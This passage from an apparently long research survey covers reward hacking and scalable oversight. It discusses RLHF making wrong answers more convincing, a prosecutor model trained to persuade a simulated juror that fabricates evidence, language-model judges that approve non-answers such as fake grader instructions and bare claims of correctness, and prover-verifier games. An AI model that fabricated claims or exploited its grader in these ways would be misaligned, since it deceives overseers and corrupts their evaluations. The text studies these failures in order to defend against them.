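Chandna and colleagues measured accuracy and the reward model's score, but no people judged the new outputs. They therefore could not measure the human false-positive rate, which was the most worrying result in the original study. A model's accuracy can stay at chance while its arguments become more persuasive, so a run in which accuracy does not fall does not rule out the original effect. The improved model still got more than a quarter of its answers wrong, and the researchers did not measure how convincing those wrong answers were.

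They do give a reason to doubt that the effect survived. Wen and colleagues explained it as a side effect of exploiting the reward model, and there is much less sign of exploitation when reward and accuracy rise together. The argument is reasonable, but it draws a conclusion about people from a run that involved no people.

They also did not rerun the reading task with the task-specific reward model, though they expect the same problem there, since that reward model was also trained without the stories. Each run with full stories took eight high-end GPUs about three days, and they had an academic budget.

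Chandna and colleagues inspected only the programming task. The study's code cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens. This might have led the model to write dense code that is harder to read, which would explain some of the evaluators' difficulty, but they write that they would be somewhat surprised if these limits explained most of the effect. The rise from 29.6 to 47.9 per cent is therefore better supported than the reading results, though it comes from ten evaluators and a single model, which was trained on a reward that the researchers built to resemble a hurried person writing two easy tests.

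### The reply on realism and intent

Wen and colleagues responded that they had built flaws into the supervision on purpose, to study the effects. But they did not prompt the models to deceive, train them on examples of deception, or explicitly reward it. They argue that if any training with an exploitable reward counted as intentional, training on ordinary human preferences would count too. They accept that intent is a matter of degree and that people may disagree about where to draw the line.

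They defend the realism of the two restrictions separately. They argue that real evaluators with little time cannot check a long document for every answer, so a reward model without the document stands in for them, as judges without the story did in the debate research. They also say that cutting long inputs is common in popular training software, and that many companies lack the computing power that the largest developers have for long texts.

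The first defence is the better one, but it has a gap. The judges in the debate research could not read the story, but a program checked quotations for them, and some also heard from an opposing side. The reward model in the Wen study had neither kind of help. The second defence explains how the cuts happened, but it doesn't make them a good model of human oversight. The cuts restrict the prover, so it cannot find the right answer even if it tries. Chandna and colleagues say a production team would treat this as a bug and fix it.

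Neither side disputes that a judge without the evidence cannot reward correctness. Such a judge sees only the argument and cannot tell a true one from an equally polished false one, so *a* equals *b* in the approval formula and a model gains no approval by being right more often.

The sides disagree about how often real training is like this. The evaluators in the human study had the passage, but few people can read several thousand words in three minutes, let alone check an argument against them. Many people who rate a chatbot's answers have neither the sources nor the time to look for them. But a developer can often give the reward model the relevant document, and in the one setting where Chandna and colleagues did this, accuracy improved by over 20 points. They also accept that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, and say this has already happened in production systems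 that learned from users' own reactions. They doubt, though, that the study measures how strong the effect is when paid annotators supply the feedback.

Fluri has since joined Gupta, Nutter and colleagues in a broader critique, the position paper *Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research Needs Stronger Evidence* (2026). They argue that many studies of deception and similar failures over-interpret model behaviour because they rely on vague concepts, fragile datasets and weak experimental design.

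### A prosecutor and a simulated juror

*Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (Wei, Desai and colleagues, 2026) describes a later experiment that withheld the evidence from the judge by design. It used records of criminal trials held at the Old Bailey in London between 1674 and 1913. One language model plays the prosecutor and has a numbered list of the evidence. Another, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, plays a juror who learns about the evidence only from the prosecutor. After each of three exchanges, the juror gives a probability that it will convict. The prosecutor's reward is the rise in that probability over the game, plus a small bonus for correct formatting.

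They trained the prosecutor on 1,121 cases and tested it on another 100. The prompt included the instruction "Be honest about what you present." A stubborn juror starts at a probability of 0.1. Before training, that probability rose by an average of 0.49 with Qwen3-4B as the prosecutor and 0.37 with the larger Qwen3-8B. After 100 training steps, the average rise was 0.86 for both, close to the maximum of 0.9.

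The number of invented pieces of evidence also grew, from about one per game to more than six. By the end, nearly every game against the stubborn juror contained some false information, compared with about 73 per cent of games for a model trained against a neutral juror who started at 0.5. The prosecutors also pressed the juror more directly, with phrases such as "I urge you to update your belief". Both models also fabricated information in two scenarios outside their training, one in which a seller tries to get a buyer to view a house and one in which a nutritionist advises a patient.

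Wei and colleagues labelled 8,800 games for 42 persuasion strategies, 31 legitimate and 11 not, and measured how strongly each was associated with the juror's final belief, controlling for the strength of the case and the type of prompt. False information, misrepresentation and pressing the juror to adopt a stated belief were among the strategies most strongly associated with success. Some legitimate strategies, such as logical argument, also did well, so lying was not the only way to win. The reward did not distinguish legitimate strategies from illegitimate ones, so training could settle on whichever successful strategy was easiest to find.

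The prosecutor model did not always identify its own fabrications as false. Wei and colleagues extracted the fabricated claims and asked models from several stages of training whether each was a true fact about the case. Models with more training accepted more of the same false claims as true, and they did worse when asked mid-trial than when asked separately. Deliberate lying therefore cannot explain all of the increase. Outcome-based training can produce false claims without any intent to deceive, and a developer who looks only for deception may miss them.

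They tested several remedies. Listing the forbidden strategies in the prompt and training on clean examples beforehand both helped at first, but much of the benefit disappeared once training on the juror's belief began. After being taught to recognise fabrications, the prosecutor scored nearly perfectly on a test of that skill, but the way it argued barely changed.

Subtracting a penalty from the reward for each forbidden strategy worked better, cutting the number of forbidden strategies per game by 56.7 per cent for the 4B model and 55.3 per cent for the 8B model, but it left the gain in persuasiveness at about 25 per cent. Adding clean examples written by a stronger model, GPT-5.4-mini, cut forbidden strategies by 72.1 and 60.5 per cent and raised the gains in persuasiveness to 31.0 and 48.5 per cent. Most of the reduction was in coercion, while false and distorted claims were harder to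 remove.

The same model played the juror and the auditor that assigned these penalties. As an auditor, it judged claims against the list of evidence, which it did not have as a juror. The roles therefore differed mainly in task and information, not in the model's ability. The penalty adds a check on the facts to a reward that had none, much as the audits did in the digit experiment.

The experiment is limited because its juror is a language model instructed to update its beliefs rationally, which may be easier or harder to fool than a person. The prosecutors are also small models, and the fabrication counts depend on the auditor's accuracy. But unlike in the Wen study, the prosecutors had everything they needed to argue truthfully, so a missing story cannot explain why they invented evidence.

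### Persuasion and factual accuracy with real listeners

Two large experiments with people measured how the accuracy of a model's claims changes when it tries harder to persuade. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 UK adults discuss political issues with one of 19 language models, each instructed to argue for a particular position. Participants rated their agreement with the position from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. The researchers then used a language model with web search to rate the accuracy of 466,769 factual claims from the conversations. Its ratings agreed closely with those of professional fact-checkers on a sample (a correlation of 0.84). By its ratings, 81 per cent of the claims were accurate.

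The part of the study closest to training on approval used a reward model that learned from 56,283 conversations to predict how much a reply would change the listener's mind. At each turn, the persuading model produced at least twelve candidate replies and sent the one with the highest predicted effect. This selection leaves the underlying model unchanged, but it favours the same kinds of replies that training on the prediction would. With open models, it moved listeners a further 2.32 points towards the assigned position and lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.22 points. Fine-tuning the same models on successful conversations made their claims 4.89 points more accurate but did not reliably make the models more persuasive.

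Other changes came with larger drops in accuracy. The most persuasive of eight prompts was an instruction to concentrate on facts and evidence. With this prompt, 62 per cent of the claims from a March 2025 version of GPT-4o were accurate, compared with 78 per cent under the other prompts. That version was also 3.50 points more persuasive than one from August 2024, and its claims were 12.53 points less accurate. OpenAI could have changed other things between the two versions, so this comparison cannot isolate persuasion as the cause.

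Two explanations fit these numbers. False claims might be more persuasive than true ones, or a model might make more claims when it tries to persuade and get more of them wrong. Hackenburg and colleagues tested this by telling one large model to use made-up information. Its share of inaccurate claims rose by 2.51 points, but it became no more persuasive. Across all the conditions, the number of inaccurate claims also had no link with persuasion after they accounted for the total number of claims. The evidence therefore favours the second explanation, though a rise of 2.51 points is a fairly weak test of the first.

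This is less worrying than a reward for lying, but it offers little protection against false claims. Listeners responded to the number of claims, and nothing in their response pushed the model to keep those claims true. The researchers estimated that, with the most persuasive settings combined, the model would make 22.1 checkable claims per conversation, compared with an average of 5.6, and that 29.7 per cent of them would be inaccurate, compared with 16.0 per cent.

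The second experiment, reported in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), compared language models with human persuaders, including elite competitive debaters. The debaters moved listeners by 8.3 points relative to a neutral chat, and the models moved them 4.6 points more than the debaters did. The models also wrote 294 words per reply, compared with the debaters' 54. When the researchers limited a model to human reply length and speed, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of about 37, and it was no more persuasive than debaters with extra coaching.

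Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims accounted for 89 per cent of the differences in persuasive effect, and the number of accurate claims for 75 per cent. Listeners seemed largely unable to tell true claims from false ones. Their sense that the other party had "lied or made things up" was almost unrelated to the share of claims that were false (a correlation of 0.05), and the feeling of having learned a lot was as strongly associated with false claims as with true ones.

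Neither experiment's main question has a right answer, because a political position cannot be correct in the way an answer about a story can. Only the supporting claims can be true or false. Participants were reporting an opinion rather than marking someone's work, and they had no reason to check anything during the conversation. Wen and colleagues' readers had a passage in front of them and earned twice as much for a right verdict as for a wrong one, yet even before any training on approval they accepted more than 40 per cent of the wrong answers.

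## Language-model judges that approve non-answers

The readers and listeners in the last section accepted wrong answers that looked or sounded right. Language models acting as judges make this mistake too, but some also accept outputs that no person would take for an answer. Developers often give such a judge the correct solution to a mathematics problem and ask whether a submitted answer matches it. Some judges approve a lone punctuation mark, the opening words of a solution with nothing after them, or a bare claim that the answer is correct.

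A developer can find such flaws by submitting non-answers to a judge and counting how many it approves, but this does not show which flaws a model will learn to exploit. In *Which Loopholes Get Found*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) point to a puzzling result by Huang and colleagues (2026), who trained models against two related judges. No model exploited the first judge, even though it accepted many non-answers. A model did exploit the second, a more accurate judge built from the first.

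### Exposure

Lyu and colleagues took 14 kinds of non-answer from earlier research, including random characters, fake instructions to the grader, and a verdict in place of an answer. A non-answer neither gives a final answer nor does any real mathematical work. For each kind, they submitted a typical example, or fresh random characters for gibberish, to seven judges as the answer to each of 471 problems, and measured each judge's false-positive rate on that kind.

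xVerify-0.5B-I, a small model built for checking answers, accepted each pattern on at most 0.4 per cent of the problems. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, the largest of the seven judges, accepted one pattern on 84.7 per cent and almost never accepted any other.

A flaw can only affect training if the model produces an output that triggers it. Lyu and colleagues therefore define a pattern's *exposure* as the number of rewarded outputs it should earn in one training step:

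exposure = answers per step × share of answers showing the pattern × judge's false-positive rate on it

Each training step used 256 answers, eight to each of 32 problems. In one run, 2.13 per cent of the model's answers claimed special authority and declared themselves correct, and the judge accepted this pattern 61 per cent of the time. The pattern's exposure, meaning the expected number of rewarded answers per step, was therefore 256 × 0.0213 × 0.61 ≈ 3.3. Another 0.59 per cent of answers announced a proof and never gave it. The judge accepted these 90 per cent of the time, but their exposure was lower, at 256 × 0.0059 × 0.90 ≈ 1.4. The model exploited the claim of authority first, at step 60, although the judge's acceptance rates alone would have suggested the missing proof. Before training began, the researchers had recorded a prediction that the model would exploit the claim of authority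 between steps 44 and 153.

### Which flaws the model exploited

All these experiments used Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small open model, and its only reward was the judge's verdict. A separate program compared each final answer with the correct one, but the model never received the results. Every ten steps, the researchers tested the model on 100 problems, twice each, and measured the share of outputs that were non-answers the judge accepted. They counted a pattern as exploited once this share had risen by at least five percentage points in two tests in a row.

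The model almost never wrote non-answers on its own, so the researchers trained it to write them before the reinforcement learning. They fine-tuned it on 2,000 of its own correct answers, with some replaced by non-answers. Each of the 14 non-answer patterns made up 0.3, 1.2 or 4.0 per cent of the examples, and together they made up about a quarter. The researchers rotated these rates across three starting versions of the model, so a pattern that was rare in one version was common in another, while the judge's false-positive rate on it stayed the same.

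There were 36 main runs of 300 steps each. Twenty-four trained each of the three versions with each of four judges, once on a set of hard problems and once on a set of easy ones. Another nine used the remaining three judges on the hard problems, and three were controls with no planted patterns.

The model exploited its judge in 12 runs. The first pattern it exploited had the highest exposure in all 12, but the highest false-positive rate in only 6. In five runs, that pattern ranked highest on neither of the two factors whose product is exposure. In the main runs, the model exploited no pattern with an exposure below 1.92, and each pattern it did exploit had been rewarded between 234 and 804 times beforehand. This fits a simple account in which the model first exploits the pattern that is rewarded at the highest rate.

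The judges' accuracy was a poor guide. The table shows the four judges that trained on both sets of problems. The researchers measured accuracy on 1,000 of the model's own answers, half right and half wrong.

| Judge | Accuracy | Runs on hard problems with exploitation |
|---|---|---|
| xVerify-0.5B-I | 0.985 | 0 of 3 |
| R1-Distill-Verifier-1.5B | 0.979 | 3 of 3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct | 0.967 | 3 of 3 |
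| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 0.933 | 1 of 3 |

The second and fourth rows are the two judges from the puzzle. The more accurate one accepted two of the patterns on 63 and 61 per cent of problems, while the model it was built from accepted them on 13 and 37 per cent. Training began from the same versions with both judges, so the difference came from what each judge accepted. Another judge, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, had an accuracy of 0.987, slightly above xVerify's, and the model being trained exploited it in both extra runs that used it with two planted patterns.

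In four more runs, the researchers tried to patch the judge by adding a rule that rejected one pattern whatever the judge decided, but the model still exploited the judge in all four. When the rule blocked the pattern that had won before, the model switched to another, and the first exploitation came only 10 or 20 steps later than it had without the patch.

### Why exploitation needed hard problems

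All the exploitation happened on hard problems, which the untrained model had solved once or twice in eight attempts. It had solved the easy ones five to seven times. The judges accepted the planted patterns equally often on hard and easy problems, about 15 per cent of the time overall.

The difference comes from how the training method turns verdicts into updates. As in the digit experiment, it compares each reward with the average for its group of eight answers, and it then divides the gap by the spread of rewards in the group. If the judge accepts a share q of the group, each accepted answer pushes the model with a strength of

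√(7(1 − q) / 8q)

Early in training, the vulnerable judges accepted around 20 per cent of answers to hard problems and 64 per cent of answers to easy ones. These rates give a strength of about 1.9 on hard problems and 0.7 on easy ones. On a hard problem, an accepted non-answer may be the only rewarded output in its group, so training reinforces it strongly.

Whether training reinforces a non-answer also depends on how often the model's other answers pass. A pattern that the judge accepts 61 per cent of the time does far better than the average answer when 20 per cent pass, but slightly worse when 64 per cent pass, in which case training should make it rarer. Judges are therefore most exploitable where the model mostly fails. However, the hard and easy problems came partly from different collections, and Lyu and colleagues did not train on hard and easy sets drawn from a single source.

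### Patterns that nobody planted

Because the non-answers were planted, these experiments explain which flaw a model exploits when it already produces several kinds of non-answer occasionally, but they cannot show how often a model starts producing them unprompted. Only 19 of the original model's 174,760 answers fell into any of the 14 kinds. Even if a judge had accepted all 19, the exposure would have been below 0.03, about 70 times lower than that of any pattern the model exploited first. The three control runs, which used the most vulnerable judge and hard problems, showed no exploitation in 300 steps.

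Training data can contain examples of cheating by accident, so planting them is not wholly artificial. Lyu and colleagues cite an experiment by Khalifa and colleagues (2026) in which cheating examples made up about 1 per cent of the fine-tuning data and the behaviour came back during reinforcement learning. Lyu and colleagues also ran six experiments with only two planted patterns, which together made up 3 to 3.8 per cent of the data. All six ended in exploitation, and each time the model exploited the pattern with higher exposure first.

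*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment suggesting that a judge can also go wrong in training when nobody has planted anything. The researchers trained small models on school mathematics problems, and a judge with 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted in training) scored each answer from 1 to 5. The judge was given the problem, the correct answer and the model's reasoning. The score of a model with 0.5 billion parameters climbed sharply, but its accuracy on test problems peaked early, and its answers filled with surplus brackets and invented formatting tags.

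That model ended at 20.7 per cent correct, compared with 52.1 per cent when it was trained with a program that checked the final answer. A larger model, with 1.5 billion parameters, fell from 37.5 to 1.9 per cent correct when trained with the judge, though this was a single run. Ackermann and colleagues describe no planted patterns, so their result makes the control runs less reassuring. The two studies used different judges, scoring scales and training settings, and either the judge or the more forceful training might explain why exploitation appeared without planted patterns.

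Their remedy, *gradient regularisation*, penalises the model for parameter values at which a small change would alter the reward a lot, on the assumption that exploits tend to be narrow peaks in the reward. The method raised the two models' final accuracy to 41.0 and 67.8 per cent. The judge remained just as easy to fool, and the researchers warn that gradient regularisation could even favour an exploit on a broad plateau.

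### Natural errors in a test suite

*When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026), an experiment with preregistered main hypotheses and analysis, found much less damage from errors that were in the verifier from the start. The verifier was a set of tests for short programming tasks, not a language model. Each task came with about three tests, and a later project had added about a hundred more. Zhang trained two copies of a small coding model on the same 250 tasks, rewarding one for passing the original tests and the other for passing the added ones. Zhang then used the added tests to grade both copies on 292 new tasks, and repeated this with five random seeds.

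After 400 steps, the copy trained on the added tests was ahead by 0.20 percentage points. The plausible range for the gap reached at most 0.75 points, half the 1.5 points that Zhang had set beforehand as the largest acceptable loss. Both copies had improved on the starting model.

The original tests had rewarded some wrong programs. About 15 per cent of the programs they accepted failed the added tests. Zhang examined all 2,821 of these failures and confirmed that 47.6 per cent of the programs were wrong, while many of the others had failed because of faults in the added tests. But the 15 per cent share hardly changed during training, and the untrained model already made most of the same kinds of mistake. Two other small models gave similar results. In a further preregistered test, both of those models trained for 800 steps with no detectable growth in rewarded errors, though the test could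 easily have missed a moderate rise in one of them.

The reward favoured wrong programs only on some tasks. On tasks where a check of the untrained model had found weak tests, 45.9 per cent of rewarded programs failed the added tests, compared with 2.1 per cent on the other tasks. The check could therefore have shown a developer where most of the problem lay before training, much as exposure does for non-answers.

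One likely reason for the milder outcome is that a wrong program that passes three tests usually helps only with that one task, so the model gains little by learning it, while a punctuation mark that a judge accepts on most problems earns a reward almost everywhere. Neither study tested this explanation. The original tests also rewarded far more right programs than wrong ones, which made real improvement the easier way to get approval. Zhang limits the finding to small models, short tasks and a few hundred steps, and the experiment could not reliably detect a true loss below about 1.5 points.

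### What accuracy on ordinary answers leaves out

R1-Distill-Verifier's accuracy of 0.979 is the average of the share of right answers it accepted and the share of wrong answers it rejected, so it accepted at most 4.2 per cent of the wrong answers in that test. Yet it accepted one kind of non-answer on 63 per cent of problems. The two figures are compatible because non-answers made up only about one in 9,000 of the original model's outputs. A test with 500 wrong answers would probably contain none, in which case a judge's handling of non-answers would not affect its score.

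Once the judge has rewarded a few hundred non-answers during training, they are no longer rare, and the 4.2 per cent figure applies to answers that the model has stopped writing. The verifier that compared only the last two digits failed in the same way. High accuracy on ordinary answers is therefore little evidence of soundness, because a sound judge must also reject wrong answers that the current model almost never writes.

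Ordinary answers can also be hard to judge, especially when they are long. *QEDBENCH* (Gonzalez, Amiri Bavandpour and colleagues, 2026) collected more than 1,300 proofs that five language models had written for university-level problems. Experts marked the proofs from 0 to 1, with 0.9 or more counting as a pass, and seven language models then marked the same proofs. GPT-5.2 Pro passed 38.0 per cent of the proofs that the experts had failed, and Llama 4 Maverick passed 74.8 per cent. Some of the failed proofs contained only one small, isolated error, so the judges were not always passing worthless arguments. No model had trained against these judges, so the rates describe how often they accept flawed proofs before anyone tries to exploit them.

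A more detailed marking guide barely changed how closely GPT-5.2 Pro agreed with the experts. Gonzalez and colleagues also found that two of the other judges gave slightly higher marks to proofs with more mathematical typesetting.

How well a judge spots errors can also depend on which model made them. In an exploratory part of the coding study, Zhang asked two large models, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and MiMo-v2.5-Pro, to tell right programs from wrong ones that had passed the original tests. Each judge's score was the chance that it rated a random right program above a random wrong one, where 0.5 is guessing. On the small model's programs, the two scored 0.89 and 0.79. On their own programs, they scored 0.62 and 0.64, and each did about as badly on the other's. The two comparisons used different programs, so they don't isolate the effect of a stronger author, but a judge's record on a weak model's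 mistakes is a poor basis for trusting it with a strong model's.

Testing a judge on deliberately bad outputs gives better information. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* studied rule-based decisions, where it was possible to compute exactly how well a model's explanation cited the reasons that mattered. Before training, the study measured how often each verifier preferred the worse of two explanations built to a known quality. One verifier checked only that the cited reasons were enough to justify the decision, and it chose wrongly 21 per cent of the time. The model trained against it learned to cite nearly everything, so its reward reached 0.94 while its true score fell from 0.73 to 0.67. A language-model judge chose wrongly 9 per cent of the time in a similar test, and the model trained against it reached a true score of 0.87, level with models trained on the exact score, though this was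 only one run with one judge.

Such a test covers only the bad outputs that its designers thought to include. Exposure has the same limit, because it ranks only known patterns. It also ranks them by how often the model produces them at the start, and a rarer pattern can later overtake a common one. In four runs, Lyu and colleagues planted a common pattern beside a rarer one that the judge accepted more often. By step 300, the rarer pattern had replaced the common one in three of them. A formal proof checker doesn't need a list of bad outputs, because it accepts a proof only if every step follows from fixed rules, but many of the questions that developers give to language-model judges have no formal version to check.

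## Cooperative and adversarial provers in two small games

The judges that approved non-answers stayed fixed while models trained against them, so any loophole a model found stayed open. The verifier can instead keep learning too, as Anil and colleagues proposed in 2021 with the *prover–verifier game*. Their prover always argues for "yes" and trains together with the verifier, a weaker or more restricted network that has to give the right answer.

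### The two losses

Training adjusts each network to reduce a number called its *loss*. Let x be a question, y its true answer (1 for yes, 0 for no), z the prover's message, and p_v(1 | x, z) the probability that the verifier answers "yes" after reading both. The verifier's loss L_v and the prover's loss L_p are

L_v = E[ −log p_v(y | x, z) ]

L_p = E[ −log p_v(1 | x, z) ]

where E is the average over questions and messages. With logarithms to base 2, a network that gives its target answer a probability of 0.9 has a loss of about 0.15. At a probability of one half the loss is 1, and it grows without limit as the probability approaches zero. If q is the verifier's probability of answering "yes", the losses on a single question are:

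| True answer | Verifier's loss | Prover's loss |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | −log q | −log q |
| No | −log(1 − q) | −log q |

The prover's loss depends only on q, so the prover still trains only on approval. It lowers its loss by helping the verifier reach the correct answer when that answer is yes, and by misleading the verifier when the correct answer is no. Training is tied to correctness through the verifier, which trains on correctness labels while the prover keeps searching for messages that fool it.

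For comparison, Anil and colleagues also trained pairs that cooperated on every question. They replaced the 1 in the prover's loss with y, which gave both networks the same loss. Misleading the verifier then doesn't lower the prover's loss, so this arrangement might seem safer.

### One bit and sixteen messages

The first game is named after the *binary erasure channel*, a model in information theory of a line that sometimes loses a bit but never flips it. The input x is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the verifier must work out which from the prover's message alone. The answer is "yes" when x is 1. The prover cannot send "1" when x is 0 or "0" when x is 1, but it can send any other message in either case. The experiment used sixteen messages, so fourteen were ambiguous.

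A verifier that accepts only when it receives "1" is complete, because the prover can send "1" whenever the input is 1. It is also sound, because no prover can send "1" when the input is 0.

We can see how adversarial training can lead to this rule by treating the fourteen ambiguous messages as a single message "?", as Anil and colleagues do in their proof. Suppose the prover starts by sending "1" for half of the ones, "0" for half of the zeros, and "?" for the rest. A "?" is then equally likely to come from a one or a zero, so the verifier does best to accept it half the time. The prover now does better to send "?" for a zero, because the verifier always rejects "0", and "1" for a one, because the verifier always accepts "1". The prover shifts toward these messages and the verifier adjusts, as the table shows with illustrative figures.

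| Ones for which the prover sends "1" | Zeros for which the prover sends "0" | Best acceptance rate for "?" |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 70% | 30% | 30% |
| 90% | 10% | 10% |
| 100% | 0% | 0% |

By the end, only zeros produce a "?", and the verifier rejects that message. Anil and colleagues prove that gradient descent, the standard method for adjusting a network in small steps, reaches this rule from any starting point at which the prover sends every permitted message at least occasionally. Their proof assumes that the verifier learns much faster than the prover, and adds a small term that keeps the verifier from becoming completely certain. In the training run they plotted, the verifier first learned to reject "0" and learned the whole rule shortly after, at around step 400.

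A cooperative pair can instead develop a code. Suppose the prover sends one ambiguous message, say "7", slightly more often for ones than for zeros. The verifier begins to accept "7". Since both networks are trained to reach the right answer, the prover then sends "7" more often for ones and less often for zeros, which strengthens the association. The pair might settle on "7" for every one and "9" for every zero, and would then never make a mistake.

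That verifier has learned its partner's habits rather than a way of checking. In training, "7" never came with a zero, but another prover could send it with one. If the verifier accepts even one ambiguous message, a prover can use it to get every zero accepted. Anil and colleagues do not report which code their cooperative networks used, but their test result fits this account.

### Attacking a frozen verifier

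Both kinds of verifier can be perfectly accurate with the prover they trained with, so accuracy during training does not distinguish them. Anil and colleagues therefore froze each verifier and attacked it in two ways. First, they kept training the prover alone, for 500 steps in the bit game. Second, they started from the prover's messages and adjusted them directly with a powerful optimiser to maximise the verifier's probability of accepting. Both attacks remove any harmless habit of the original prover that the verifier might have been relying on, and give some idea of how the verifier would perform against a stronger prover.

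In the bit game, the adversarially trained verifier accepted every 1 and rejected every 0 under both attacks. The cooperatively trained verifier accepted every 1 and every 0.

The paper reports a recall of 1.0 for both verifiers, and a precision of 1.0 after adversarial training and 0.0 after cooperative training. The precision figures are probably *specificity*, as the captions call them, which is the share of "no" questions that the verifier answers correctly. A verifier that accepts all the ones cannot have a precision of zero, and accepting everything would give 0.5 with equal numbers of ones and zeros. Read as specificity, the figures imply a false-positive rate of 0 after adversarial training and 1 after cooperative training.

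The second game uses 10 by 10 images made of red and blue pixels, each containing exactly one 3 by 3 plus sign. The prover sees the whole image and argues that the plus is blue. The verifier sees only four small windows of the image, and the prover's message determines where they go. The table shows the results for both games.

| | "Yes" questions accepted | "No" questions rejected, retrained prover | "No" questions rejected, optimised messages |
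|---|---|---|---|
| Bit game, adversarial training | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Bit game, cooperative training | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Image game, adversarial training | 100% | 100% | 99% |
| Image game, cooperative training | 100% | 0% | 0% |

Anil and colleagues also plotted where the adversarially trained verifier looked. When the plus was blue, the prover directed the verifier to it. When the plus was red, the prover directed the verifier to the patch that looked most like a blue plus. The verifier looked there and rejected the claim.

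The prover chooses where the verifier looks, but the pixels come from the image itself. In the bit game, no prover can send "1" for a zero. Both games therefore contain evidence that the prover cannot forge, and the verifier only has to learn to rely on it. A grader who scores solutions on how well they read has no such evidence.

The scores also make the method look somewhat better than it is. In the bit game, the researchers ran training until the frozen verifier scored perfectly, so the result shows that training can reach a perfect score but not how reliably. In the image game, the verifier's performance fluctuated throughout training, and they reported the best of four runs at the point where the frozen verifier had done best against optimised messages. They also point out that there might be false proofs that neither attack found.

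### Who moves first

Anil and colleagues also asked which versions of the game lead to a good verifier in theory. Each player chooses a strategy by fixing its network's parameters, and the players may choose at the same time or one after the other. In a *Nash equilibrium*, neither player can reduce its own loss by changing its strategy alone. In a *Stackelberg equilibrium*, one player, the leader, chooses first, taking into account that the other, the follower, will make its best reply.

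The question can be revealed before, between or after these choices, which gives eight possible orders. The table shows whether every complete and sound protocol is an equilibrium, and whether every equilibrium is complete and sound. Training that settles at an equilibrium can be trusted only if the second is true.

| Order of moves | Every good protocol is an equilibrium | Every equilibrium is a good protocol | Failure |
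|---|---|---|---|
| Verifier, prover, question | Yes | Yes | None |
| Verifier, question, prover | Yes | Yes | None |
| Both together, question | Yes | No | Coordination problem |
| Prover, verifier, question | No | No | Flood-the-zone |
| Prover, question, verifier | No | No | Trivial verifier |
| Question, verifier, prover | No | No | Trivial verifier |
| Question, prover, verifier | No | No | Trivial verifier |
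| Question, both together | No | No | Trivial verifier |

The *trivial verifier* appears whenever the verifier chooses its strategy after seeing the question. If the input in the bit game is 1 and the verifier knows this when it chooses, the rule "accept everything" gives both players a loss of zero. Neither player then has any reason to change, even though the rule is wrong whenever the input is 0.

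*Flood-the-zone* appears when the prover commits first. It is named after the disinformation tactic of putting out so much material that people can no longer tell what is true. In a simplified version of the bit game, the prover can either identify the input honestly, with "1" for ones and "0" for zeros, or always send "?". If it is honest, the verifier rejects every zero and the prover's loss is infinite. If it always sends "?", the verifier can only guess, and the prover's loss is 1. The prover therefore always sends "?", which reveals nothing about the input.

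The same reasoning applies to messages that reveal a little about the answer. A verifier that makes the best use of the messages accepts half the time on average, because half the answers are yes. Lowering the acceptance probability on some questions raises the prover's loss by more than an equal increase on others reduces it, so the prover does best when the verifier accepts with probability 0.5 on every question. If its messages led the verifier to accept with probability 0.8 on half the questions and 0.2 on the other half, its loss would be about 1.32 instead of 1. In the step-by-step training described earlier, the prover reveals information about the answer because, unlike a prover that moves first, it ignores how the verifier will respond to each adjustment.

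The *coordination problem* arises when both players choose at once. If the prover always sends "?" and the verifier accepts every message half the time, neither can do better by changing strategy alone, because the verifier treats all messages alike and the prover always sends the same one. Anil and colleagues experimentally found two ways to make this less likely. They updated the verifier several times for each prover update, and they first trained the prover to solve the task itself, so that its early messages would carry some information. Too much of this initial training made the results worse.

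All three failures disappear when the verifier commits to a rule before it sees the question and before the prover replies. The rule then has to work on both ones and zeros, against the prover's most effective reply. Accepting any ambiguous message with positive probability incurs a loss on zeros, and sometimes rejecting "1" incurs a loss on ones. Accepting only "1" incurs no loss, so the verifier, as leader, chooses that rule.

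The proof assumes that the verifier can choose at least one complete and sound rule, and that some prover can supply the proofs the rule needs. Under these assumptions, the game selects such a rule. The proof gives no reason to think that one exists for a particular task, or that a network of a given size could carry it out.

The two attacks match the two successful orders: retraining the prover against a frozen verifier matches the order in which the question comes last, and optimising a message for a known question matches the order in which the prover moves last. The attacks are therefore a partial check on whether training has reached a verifier-leading equilibrium. Anil and colleagues needed such a check because they did not train in that order. Calculating how the prover would respond to each change in the verifier takes a lot of computation, so they updated the two networks in turn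 and looked for a Nash equilibrium. Every verifier-leading Stackelberg equilibrium of the game is also a Nash equilibrium, but some Nash equilibria are not verifier-leading Stackelberg equilibria.

### Worst cases and several provers

The 2021 theorem covers a single message from the prover and a verifier with a perfect rule available. Furer and colleagues showed that perfect soundness restricts a proof system to claims that have short written proofs, so the theorem leaves out much of what interaction can do. In *Neural Interactive Proofs*, Hammond and Adam-Day (2024) use a small constructed problem to argue that the theorem fails once the verifier may toss coins and sometimes be wrong, because an equilibrium of the 2021 game is then neither necessary nor sufficient for a valid protocol.

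The problem comes from averaging the loss over questions. Suppose 98 claims in every 100 are true, and the best available protocol gives the wrong verdict on 10 per cent of true claims and 10 per cent of false ones, so it is wrong about 10 claims in 100. Accepting every claim would be wrong about only 2, so a verifier that minimises its average error will accept them all, including the false ones.

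Hammond and Adam-Day therefore replace the average with the worst case. Let c be the verifier's highest probability of rejecting any true claim, and s its highest probability of accepting any false one, both with the current prover. The losses become

L_v = c + s

L_p = c − s

Accepting everything now gives the verifier a loss of 0 + 1 = 1, and tossing a coin gives ½ + ½ = 1. The protocol with 10 per cent errors has a loss of 0.2. Hammond and Adam-Day count a protocol as valid if its two error bounds add up to less than 1, with the soundness bound holding against every prover. They prove that if a problem has a valid protocol, its valid protocols are exactly the approximate verifier-leading equilibria of this game. The approximation is loose enough to admit any verifier whose two errors sum to less than 1, so a verifier that accepts some false claims 90 per cent of the time could qualify.

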